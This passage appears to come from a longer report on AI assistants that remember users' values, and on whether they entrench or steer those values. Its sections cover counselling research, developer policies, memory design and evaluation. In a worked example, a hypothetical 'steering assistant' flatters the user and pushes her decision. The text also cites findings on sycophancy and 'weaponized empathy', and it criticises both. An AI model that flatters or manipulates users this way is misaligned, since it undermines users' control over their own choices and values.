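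In *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counseling* (1997), Susan Michie and colleagues used recorded consultations to test how non-directive the counselling was. The counsellors gave advice and made evaluative remarks, and neither they nor their clients described the sessions as uniformly non-directive. The counsellors therefore often fell short of their own standard, but they may not have changed anyone's values, because a counsellor can direct a client towards a blood test without affecting what she cares about.

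The non-directive approach owes much to the psychologist Carl Rogers, who thought therapists should offer warmth and understanding and let clients find their own direction. In 1966, Charles Truax analysed recordings of a long therapy that Rogers had conducted. He found that Rogers responded with more warmth or understanding to some kinds of remark than to others, and that the client tended to make the favoured kinds more often. This was a single case, and a client might gain insight during therapy for other reasons. But if Rogers unintentionally encouraged some remarks, an assistant trained on people's approval probably does so too.

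William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing to help people change habits such as heavy drinking, and the method is openly directional. The counsellor listens for anything the client says in favour of change and invites her to say more. Miller and Rollnick recognised that this is inappropriate for some decisions, such as whether to donate a kidney. For those, they advise the counsellor to make a deliberate decision to stay neutral and then give both sides equal attention, including asking as many follow-up questions about one as about the other. They treat neutrality as a skill that takes practice, since a counsellor who just follows the conversation may encourage one side without noticing.

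Giving equal attention to both sides of a choice can still push a person toward one of them. Counsellors sometimes use an exercise called a decisional balance, in which the client explores the pros and cons of changing and of staying as she is. When Miller and Gary Rose reviewed the research in 2015, they concluded that the exercise tended to weaken commitment to change in people who were still ambivalent. If the result carries over from habits to values, a balanced list of pros and cons would tend to entrench an undecided user's current values. It may not carry over, because someone who drinks too much often already knows that she ought to stop, while someone who is unsure about her duty to strangers may not lean either way.

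### The objection that reflection takes sides

The argument so far rests on the assumption that examining one's values is good. Some people disagree, or think other things matter more. A monk who has vowed obedience may see constant questioning of his vow as a temptation. A believer may see her faith as a gift to guard rather than a hypothesis to test. In some families, even asking whether you owe your parents anything is disloyal. An assistant that regularly invites such people to reconsider their values isn't neutral between their way of life and one that prizes self-examination.

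Examination can also damage a value. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of them his wife. Williams said that if the man stops to ask whether morality permits him to favour her, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might reasonably hope that he would save her simply because she is his wife. An assistant that asked him every year to justify his loyalty would be treating it as a conclusion that depends on argument, and he might come to see it that way himself.

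The tools contain this bias. Lara and Deckers describe an ethics app in which users judge an option by its effects on utility, rights, justice, the common good and virtue, and rank these by importance. Someone who starts by asking what God commands would have to fit that under one of the five headings. Lara and Deckers also write that morality depends on people forming their positions by reasoning and not by blind faith. They were criticising obedience to machines, but a monk might see this as a criticism of his own obedience. Lang's adviser has a similar limit, since Lang argues that a user can't coherently use personalisation to submit herself to a dictatorial assistant, even if she believes that there are moral facts and that the assistant knows them better than she does.

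Defenders of reflection can argue that the contrast with tradition is exaggerated. Jewish scholars have argued over the law for centuries, Jesuits examine their consciences daily, and a disciple of Confucius said that he examined himself three times a day. An assistant could support these practices without introducing outside values. But people here mostly examine their conduct by the tradition's own standards. A Jesuit would probably welcome an assistant that helped him notice he had been impatient, but asking whether he should still be a Jesuit would go beyond examining his conduct by those standards.

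Nobody has to use the assistant, and a person can decide, after some thought, to stop thinking about a question. This makes the bias easier to defend but doesn't remove it, since even that defence puts reflection first. Supporters of reflection do better to admit that they are taking a side and to limit their commitment. They most need to protect a person's ability to reconsider if she wants to. The monk can accept that, because a vow he couldn't question would hardly be his own. An assistant could answer his doubts honestly whenever he raised them and never hide the arguments for leaving, without asking him each month whether he still believed. This restraint makes his values more likely to stay as they are, which seems an acceptable drawback for someone who has asked for it. The same restraint would be a poor default for people who have never said what they want.

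### Norms that suit the assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI system should meet standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. This offers a way to set the default without first finding a neutral standpoint. A narrow system would follow criteria specific to its task, and a general assistant would follow "the normative ideal of a good assistant".

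We already judge people's neutrality this way. A judge who comforted one party during a trial would be failing at her job, but encouraging a believer to pray is part of a chaplain's job. Neither has to be neutral about everything. On this approach, a meditation app could encourage patience because its users came for that. A tax program should not comment on whether its user gives enough to charity, but it should tell her about the tax relief if she donates.

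Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of nurses, who may learn to focus on holistic care and on speaking up for patients, and physicians, who may concentrate on diagnosis and treatment, although both follow the same principles of medical ethics. If a developer pooled both groups' preferences, the result might suit neither role. An assistant for nurses might therefore be right to ask a patient what matters to her, even if an assistant that reads scans should not.

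Roles give less guidance when an assistant has many of them. In one day, the same system may help the woman with a spreadsheet, draft her letter to the hospice and discuss her brother with her. A good friend might ask about the woman's duties to her family, which a good secretary wouldn't do. "A good assistant" is too vague to settle which standard applies, and people who disagree about reflection will also disagree about what a good assistant does.

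Negotiation could settle some of this, but it would favour people who can take part. Li warns that asking communities to work out and communicate their values puts the burden on them, and that the quality of the result may depend on their social infrastructure. A large church can send a delegation to a developer's consultation, but a small sect or a scattered group of migrants probably can't. Members of such groups would then get an assistant whose idea of good support came from other people. Letting users choose between several published roles would help if the roles really differed.

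### Users who threaten others

Lang tests his proposal against the case of an aspiring eugenicist who sincerely believes that humanity's highest good is to eradicate disability, by coercive sterilisation if necessary. An adviser that helped the eugenicist live up to his ideals might make him more determined and more likely to act on them.

Lang first accepts this drawback, since most technologies can serve bad ends. That is easier for the adviser's users to accept than for the people whom the eugenicist wants to sterilise. Lang also suggests that developers could exclude values well outside the "Overton window", the range of views the public currently considers acceptable. This would probably exclude the eugenicist today. But in 1927, the United States Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law, and many respectable people approved. An adviser that followed public opinion then would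 have helped the eugenicist, and might have turned away some of his more radical critics.

Lang finds it more compelling to reply that his adviser would use co-reasoning to make people, including the eugenicist, examine themselves, rather than simply strengthen the values they already have. If self-knowledge tends to make people give up bad values sooner, the eugenicist would end up better than if nobody had questioned him. Lang adds, in the spirit of Mill, that people give up a value more decisively after they have taken it seriously and seen it fail.

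This may be right about some people, but Lang gives no evidence for the tendency he relies on. Self-examination could also make the eugenicist more consistent in his eugenics. Suppose he suddenly feels sympathy for a disabled neighbour and asks the adviser why he is wavering. As with Huckleberry Finn, the adviser might mistake his sympathy for a lapse and help him overcome it. Other people would also suffer the failures he is supposed to learn from.

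The safety of the people he threatens is a better reason to limit what the adviser does. It can discuss his beliefs and question him by the same rules as anyone else, but it shouldn't help him plan or overcome his scruples. If a man wanted to leave the movement, it could help him keep his resolve. Treating joining and leaving differently departs from procedural neutrality. But because this exception is based on other people's safety and not on a view about which life would be better for him, it need not extend to values that are merely shallow. Lang's other example is a teenager who wants to be an online influencer, and an assistant can treat her ambition like anyone else's.

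### Children and people in crisis

The argument for leaving people's values alone depends on their having thought about those values. A six-year-old has thought about few of hers, and adults are right to try to shape them. If she asks whether it's all right to hit her brother, it would be absurd for an assistant to set out both sides. Even so, her parents and teachers have a role in her upbringing that a software company doesn't, so an assistant for young children should probably teach only what nearly everyone accepts and refer other moral questions to parents and teachers.

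Teenagers are a harder case. Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells the assistant that she no longer shares her parents' religion. Helping her parents to bring her back would betray her trust, and urging her to leave would let the developer take over her parents' role. Procedural neutrality is valuable here. The assistant could ask about her doubts in the same way that it would ask a fifteen-year-old from an atheist family about starting to go to church, and it could encourage both to talk to an adult they trust.

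In a crisis, a person may sincerely disown values she would normally hold. If someone in despair says that her life no longer matters to her, an assistant should help her stay safe and reach other people, rather than treat this as a change of mind and explore its pros and cons with her. Helping her in this way need not involve a verdict on her values, since it only postpones the question until she can think about it properly. Less acute vulnerability calls for caution too. Lang expects an adviser to have too much influence on people who are impressionable or isolated. He suggests that where a user has no firm view of her own needs, the adviser should influence her conservatively by default, for example by keeping to formal text and stating facts in the least biasing way available.

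### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Developers have had to choose between these kinds of neutrality, at least implicitly. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. It states that Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life. Claude should also give weight to her long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic or imposing its own idea of what is good for her.

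Anthropic suggests that Claude draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life. The company counts flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. It counts honesty, encouraging real connection and supporting a person's growth as signs of care. These aims aren't neutral, because Claude is supposed to want certain things for its users, though they are general enough that most people would want them too. A hermit might not want them, and could find that Claude kept gently recommending company, much as it is meant to show someone who relies on it for emotional support that it cares about her having other sources of support.

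Anthropic also takes a side on reflection. It wants Claude to avoid fostering reliance that isn't in a person's interest, but it accepts reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection", such as that of someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. Like other tests based on a person's approval, this one is weak when the assistant has shaped that approval, for instance by giving the person a moral verdict after every quarrel. The test also applies a standard that is rejected by people who think obedience matters more than self-examination.

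OpenAI's rules are closer to neutrality of aim. The company publishes them in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults in the first version, from 2024. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* put the idea differently, saying that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda", with objectivity as the default.

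The later wording leaves more room for helping people to reflect, because an assistant can challenge a user's reasoning without having an agenda. But that wording doesn't rule out accidental steering. Objectivity requires an assistant to report accurately what a charity achieves, but it doesn't determine whether the assistant should mention that or the user's rent first.

OpenAI did recognise that silence has an effect. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes the 2025 version: "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". Taken literally, this counts some omissions as steering, which brings the rule closer to one about effects.

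Both companies also let businesses that build on their models adjust these defaults, so how the assistant should behave depends partly on its role. Anthropic says Claude should generally follow an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics even if a user asks, because a business could plausibly have a good reason for it and the potential for harm is low. A budgeting app that runs on Claude could therefore keep making the woman's monthly transfers and decline to talk about whether she still believes in them.

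## What supporting reflection involves in practice

Published rules like these leave most of the detail to each assistant's designer, who has to decide what goes into the record of a user's values, how long an entry lasts, and what the assistant does when the user contradicts an entry. Most choices that reduce the risk of entrenchment or steering take some of the user's time, and a few create a smaller risk of the same kind.

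### Dates, sources and expiry

In January, the woman's assistant stored only that she regards giving as a duty. A more useful entry would also include when she said it, her own words, the circumstances (such as a New Year's resolution with a friend) and a date after which the assistant stops relying on the entry unless she renews it.

The date and the quotation help the assistant avoid entrenchment, because they let it distinguish a resolution she made eight months ago from a conviction she repeated last week. The circumstances help it avoid attributing someone else's values to her. If she gave to an animal shelter because a friend had asked for donations instead of birthday presents, the donation is weak evidence of her own views on animals.

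*HabitusMem* (2026), which tests AI memory, includes a case in which a user says she has got into jasmine tea and later buys some, either for herself or as a birthday present for her sister. The memories recorded the gift correctly in all ten cases of this kind. But under the answer key, the assistant was supposed to recommend something completely new, although the user had said she liked the tea herself. *HabitusMem* acknowledges that a faithful memory can record both that she likes the tea and that she bought it for her sister. Even when the records are good, someone has to judge what they imply.

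Expiry is harder to design. In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), a proposed memory system, every stored fact has a readable category and a rule for how long it lasts, and the user can change both. Being a software engineer counts as core identity and is "always relevant", while a three o'clock meeting soon expires. A value fits neither category well. Filing the pledge under core identity would entrench it, and deleting it after a month would lose a conviction she may still hold. A review date seems better, and the following January is an obvious choice for the pledge. After that date, the assistant could keep the entry as history but stop planning around it.

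Users have asked for similar controls to protect their privacy. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted timed deletion and a way to separate recent memories from long-term ones.

Review dates make people renew values they never doubted, and being asked may itself raise doubts. Someone with thirty recorded values would face a question every twelve days. The designer could limit reviews to values that the assistant acts on, such as the one behind the transfers, and have it gradually forget the others unless the user mentions them again. That would put people who rarely talk about their values at a disadvantage.

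### What the user said and what the assistant inferred

An assistant should store its conclusions about a person separately from the person's own statements, and link each conclusion to the messages behind it. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that does this with a person's exported ChatGPT history. Eighteen regular users rated 215 of its inferences about themselves. They judged 77 per cent accurate and about 10 per cent both inaccurate and uncomfortable to read. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another wanted to be able to reply "I only asked you one time" when the tool inferred a habit from a single request.

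Links to the original messages would make both mistakes easy to spot. The error rate may not apply to commercial systems, because the researchers' tool made its own inferences instead of displaying ChatGPT's. But the participants' wishes are still informative. Some wanted to correct an inference, while others accepted it as true and wanted to limit who could use it.

An assistant may also make systematic errors when it infers a person's values. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people texted a chatbot for a month, and a language model used their messages to predict their answers to a standard values questionnaire. The predictions matched people's answers moderately well, but overestimated self-direction (the importance of thinking and acting for oneself) and underestimated tradition. An assistant that relied on such profiles would tend to favour independence over custom in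 its advice to everyone, even if no developer chose this.

Letting the user see the profile gives her a chance to correct it, but it may also persuade her that the profile is right. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), from the same project, reports that 5 of the 20 participants preferred the model's portrait of their values to their own. They may have been right, since people don't always know themselves well, but they could also have given up an accurate answer because the chart looked certain. A designer can reduce this risk by asking the user to describe her values before showing her what the assistant has inferred.

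All this checking takes effort. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) warns that minority groups may have to put in the most effort to personalise a system, because its defaults suit them least. Control over the record also has a drawback for people who expect to waver. In a weak moment, the woman can delete the pledge she had asked the assistant to remind her of. The designer could give her a week to restore a deleted entry, provided the assistant doesn't use it in the meantime.

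### When to challenge and when to stay silent

An assistant that pointed out every conflict between what a user says and what she does would be tiresome. If a vegetarian eats fish at a wedding, the assistant can let it pass. It has more reason to speak when the user has asked it to, when she is about to do something she can't easily undo, or when its own earlier advice may have changed her mind. It should mention that possible influence even if she hasn't asked, because she may have no other way of finding out.

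An assistant that stays silent avoids nagging people or implying that their values need defending, but it leaves gradual changes unexamined. If it waits for a clear contradiction, it will miss the user who makes each monthly payment with a little less conviction. An occasional question at an agreed time, such as during a yearly budget review, would catch some of these cases without surprising her when she is tired.

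Users could also choose how much the assistant challenges them. One might want no challenge unless she asks, while another might want the assistant to question her whenever she departs from a recorded value. However, people who like agreement most will probably choose the least challenge, and a setting can go out of date. At every setting, the assistant should therefore answer direct questions honestly, avoid hiding reasons against the user's view, and disclose any part it played in changing the user's values.

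A higher setting achieves little if it only adds a paragraph of mild caveats. In an opinion piece for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou warn that an instruction such as "challenge my assumptions" easily becomes a ritual. They recommend procedures instead, such as asking a question before revealing the answer you favour, or asking it with and without the assistant's memory. They cite a 2026 study that used two weeks of interaction data from 38 people. The models often agreed with users more when given information about them, and condensed memory profiles caused the largest increases in three of the five models.

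An assistant could make this comparison itself. When the woman asks what to do with her bonus, it could answer once with her record and once without it. If only the first answer puts charity at the top, she can see how the January note affects the advice. The second answer isn't neutral either, because it still reflects the developer's influence. Reading two answers also takes longer.

Sometimes the assistant should direct the woman to experiences and people outside the conversation. Tomašev and colleagues note that the experiences that transform people are mostly beyond an assistant's knowledge. It can't tell her what an afternoon volunteering at the hospice would mean to her, but it can suggest she try one. Her sister, who saw how she was during the summer, may also disagree with her for reasons no model would produce. Staiman and Zhou similarly want AI criticism in research to supplement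 colleagues who have "genuinely different histories and incentives".

Suggesting that she talk to someone else keeps the assistant from becoming the only one she consults. But some users have nobody safe to ask, and the assistant can influence her decision by choosing the person. The friend who made the resolution with her will probably say something different from a brother who thinks charities waste money. The assistant can avoid choosing by asking whom she would like to talk to.

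### The September conversation in four versions

Suppose the woman writes, "Cancel the charity transfers. I don't think giving is a duty any more." The next payments are due on Friday, and one goes to the hospice that looked after her mother.

A stabilising assistant replies, "In January you told me that giving was a duty and asked me to hold you to it. I'll leave Friday's payments in place, and we can talk again at the end of the month." She may be grateful later if she is only lapsing, but if she has changed her mind, the assistant is spending her money on a value she no longer holds.

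A compliant assistant replies, "Done. I've cancelled the transfers and noted that you don't see giving as a duty." This respects her right to decide and takes five seconds. But it also treats her remark as replacing her pledge, and she never learns that the assistant's own budgets may have influenced her.

A steering assistant cancels them too, and adds, "Good for you. Pledges like that often come from guilt, and you've had a hard year. Shall I put the money towards your holiday?" She will probably like this answer. It gives her a flattering explanation for her decision that she hadn't offered, and finding another use for the money makes the change harder to reverse. An assistant could just as easily steer her the other way by replying with a photograph of a child the charity has helped.

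A reflective assistant pauses the transfers before asking about the decision. It might say, "I've paused all the transfers, so nothing will go out on Friday. In January you asked me to question you if you ever wanted to stop. Is this a good time, or would you rather leave it?"

She says it's fine, and the assistant asks what has changed since January. She explains that she spent the summer looking after her father and now thinks her first duty is to the people near her.

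"Since April I've listed these payments under 'optional spending' in your budgets," it says. "I chose that wording. Could it have affected how you see them?"

She thinks it might have, a little, but says she would have reached the same view after this summer. The assistant asks whether she wants to stop the hospice payment as well. She decides to keep that one and cancel the rest. The assistant cancels the others and shows her the new entry in her record, with the date and her own words about the people near her. It offers to bring the subject up again in January, but she says no and it drops the matter.

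The assistant pauses the payments before asking anything because the money is hers and she has told it to stop. She can make up a missed payment later, but she can't easily get back money that a charity has received. The pause keeps the payment details in place, so she can restart the payments just by asking. If she is lapsing, though, the pause lets her do so for at least a month. Someone worried about this could arrange in January for any cancellation to take effect only after a week.

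The assistant's questions aren't neutral, but it asks about the hospice because her instruction covered that payment, and about the budget label because it was responsible for the label. It doesn't ask about the people the other charities help, or about the holiday.

The assistant stops as soon as she declines to talk or has given her answer, and it doesn't judge her reasons. It doesn't ask again in October or later unless she raises the subject, changes course again or has agreed to a review. If she had preferred at the start not to discuss the subject, the assistant would have marked the January entry as disputed and stopped using it when advising her. If she had talked only about the rent, the assistant could have offered once to reduce the payments or suspend them until the new year, because she might still want a pledge she could afford.

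The same rules should apply if she wants to give more. Suppose she asks to double her pledge after months of reading the assistant's lists of charities ranked by lives saved per pound. The assistant should ask what has changed and whether those lists influenced her. Unlike with a cancellation, it should hold the extra money back while they talk, because she couldn't reverse that payment.

### What studies of structured reflection have measured

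Several studies have found that structured reflection helps people express or act on their values, but none measured moral growth.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested whether a reflective conversation helps an AI system learn what someone means by a value. Twenty-one people at the University of Waterloo watched a blue character gather apples in a grid world where each orchard belonged to a different character, and explained whether the blue character was behaving respectfully. A language model (GPT-3.5) guessed which features they were basing their judgments on, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider. Participants said which features mattered to them and could revise their definition of respectful behaviour. The model then asked about the case where its prediction was least certain.

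Afterwards, each participant labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers tested how well a model could predict the labels after reading the conversation. Its balanced accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. A model that had seen the participant's examples and explanations, but no reflective dialogue, reached 59 per cent. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should endanger, and the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. The size of that gap is very uncertain because there were only nine participants (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4 to 27 points).

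The benefit also depended on the task. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels did worse than the reflective method on the orchards, at 59 per cent, but better on the car dilemmas, at 79 per cent. The reflective conversations used only four to six examples.

Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from the system influencing the participants. They labelled the scenarios after the conversation, and several had changed their idea of respect because of features the system suggested. Blair and colleagues see these changes as refinements, and they may be, but accuracy would rise in the same way if the suggestions had steered people. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the system helped participants work out what they meant by respect or gave them a meaning.

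Researchers have studied medical decisions much more. Doctors and hospitals give patients decision aids, such as booklets or websites, for choices where the best option depends on what the patient cares about. Some aids include a values-clarification exercise, in which a patient might rate how much she minds each side effect, list pros and cons, or say how many years of life she would give up to avoid a disability.

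Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed randomised trials of 43 such exercises. In the 11 studies that reported whether patients' choices matched their stated values, the exercises reduced the share of patients with a mismatch by 4 percentage points. In 14 trials with complete data, they also slightly reduced decisional conflict (how uncertain, uninformed or unsupported patients felt about the choice), by 0.2 standard deviations.

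Exercises that calculated which option best fitted a patient's ratings produced the most consistent choices. This result is partly circular, as Witteman and colleagues recognise. If a website shows a patient that her ratings favour surgery and she then chooses surgery, her choice counts as consistent whether or not the ratings reflected what she cares about. About two-fifths of the trials used imaginary decisions, and not all of them checked whether patients understood the facts.

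The outcomes don't always improve together. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, found that an exercise made patients' choices fit their values better, but didn't make them feel clearer about those values or less conflicted. In a trial that Witteman and colleagues included, 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer had better conversations about future care after an open discussion of what mattered to them, but they were also more distressed. The distress doesn't prove that the discussion failed, since some truths are upsetting. More reassuringly, *The Meaning of Screening* reports that a 2024 review of 209 trials of decision aids, with more than 107,000 participants, found better knowledge (by 12 points out of 100) and no evidence of increased anxiety or regret.

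These results support building some structure into an assistant's questions, particularly before a big decision. Open discussion is closest to what a chatbot does by default, and its results in the trials were not strong. But a consistency score measures choices against the person's stated values, so an assistant that stabilises those values would do well on it. A patient who realised halfway through the exercise that she had overstated how much she cared about living longer, and chose accordingly, would count as inconsistent unless she changed her ratings.

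### Testing an assistant for entrenchment and steering

Current evaluations of assistants mostly assume fixed preferences, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out, although people's goals can shift considerably over months of use.

Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to use an assistant for a year and 1,000 to do without one. Everyone says at the start and at the end how much people owe to strangers. The results, which are invented, look like this:

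| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Revised their view | 80 (8%) | 140 (14%) |
| Now think people owe strangers less | 60 | 72 |
| Now think people owe strangers more | 20 | 68 |

The first row is a reason to suspect entrenchment, because a six-point gap is very unlikely to arise by chance in groups this large (95 per cent confidence interval about 3 to 9). The other rows are a reason to suspect steering, because three-quarters of the assistant's users who revised their view moved in the same direction, while those who revised theirs in the other group split almost evenly.

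Some revisions to moral judgements are only noise, possibly a large share of them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 404 people chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated choice between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some people seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others varied with no clear pattern.

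Judging a pair of patients is different from stating a value, but the same problem could affect the invented study. An assistant that keeps reminding people what they said in January may make their December answers more consistent without making their values any more fixed. The 8 per cent would then partly reflect better memory. Asking everyone again a few weeks later, and counting only changes that last, would remove some of the noise.

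The lean in one direction is also ambiguous. People who used the assistant were slightly less likely than the others to decide that people owe strangers less (60 against 72), and much less likely to decide that people owe strangers more (20 against 68). The assistant may have held back the second kind of change more than the first, without pushing anybody towards either view. Or it may have corrected a common factual mistake about what charities achieve, which could give many people good reason to move the same way.

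Passing the test wouldn't rule out a problem with an assistant either. Both groups might show 14 per cent even if the assistant entrenched half its users and unsettled the rest, and the results would show no lean if it pushed equal numbers in each direction.

Researchers can test even-handedness more directly by examining the assistant's replies. They would pair users who are similar in age, time spent with the assistant and quality of reasoning, but whose values are moving in opposite directions, with one giving up a pledge to charity and the other making one. If the assistant challenges 60 per cent of those giving up a pledge and 25 per cent of those making one, it seems to favour giving.

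However, the assistant may have a good reason to challenge people more often when they drop a pledge than when they make one. People who drop a pledge may have asked for questions in advance, as the woman did, while people who make one usually haven't. The researchers could check this by comparing only pairs in which neither person had asked. Counting challenges also ignores their force, since one remark about dying children may influence someone more than three polite questions. Equal rates would show only that the procedure is even-handed. Measuring its effects would still require the year-long comparison.

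### Who should set the limits

Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of limits on personalisation. The law forbids some things, such as generating child abuse material. Within the law, each developer sets its own rules, for instance on whether a user can adapt a model to extreme political views. Within those rules, users can personalise the model as they like.

This works well for content that threatens other people, but entrenchment and steering mostly affect the user herself, and they can happen through settings that look harmless. Kirk and colleagues mention memory as something users might adjust freely because it creates few risks to others. That seems right, but it doesn't protect a user from a memory system that the developer designed to keep her as a customer. Some rules at the higher levels should therefore restrict the developer rather than the user. A law could give people the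 right to see, correct and delete what an assistant has recorded about their values, and let them decide how much the assistant should challenge them.

Other companies' access to the record needs limits too, because a list of someone's values is useful to anyone who wants to persuade her. On a five-point scale, participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues rated their comfort with the AI company's use of an inference at 3.75 on average, compared with 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that act on a user's behalf.

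Developers shouldn't be the only ones to run the tests for entrenchment and steering, since they have an interest in the results. Outside researchers could run them with users who agree to share their conversations, although those users may differ from the ones who decline. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes assistants that keep records of values, which users can inspect and contest, but it still lists how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open problem. A regulator that required a pass mark now would be relying on unvalidated measures. Requiring developers to publish the results would be more modest, and it would let others debate what the results mean.

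User ratings can't replace these tests. Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to give above-average ratings to conversations in which they hand over their judgement. In September, the woman would probably give the steering assistant a thumbs up for its sympathy and might mark the reflective one down for asking questions when she wanted something cancelled. Kirk and colleagues note that learning from explicit ratings can also amplify a user's existing preferences. Feeling understood is a poor guide too. In a study by Yun and colleagues, 13 of the 20 participants came away convinced that AI can understand human values. The researchers warn that a system could exploit this impression to mislead people, which they call "weaponized empathy". Ratings are still useful for things a user can judge on the spot, such as whether a question was clear or came at a bad moment.
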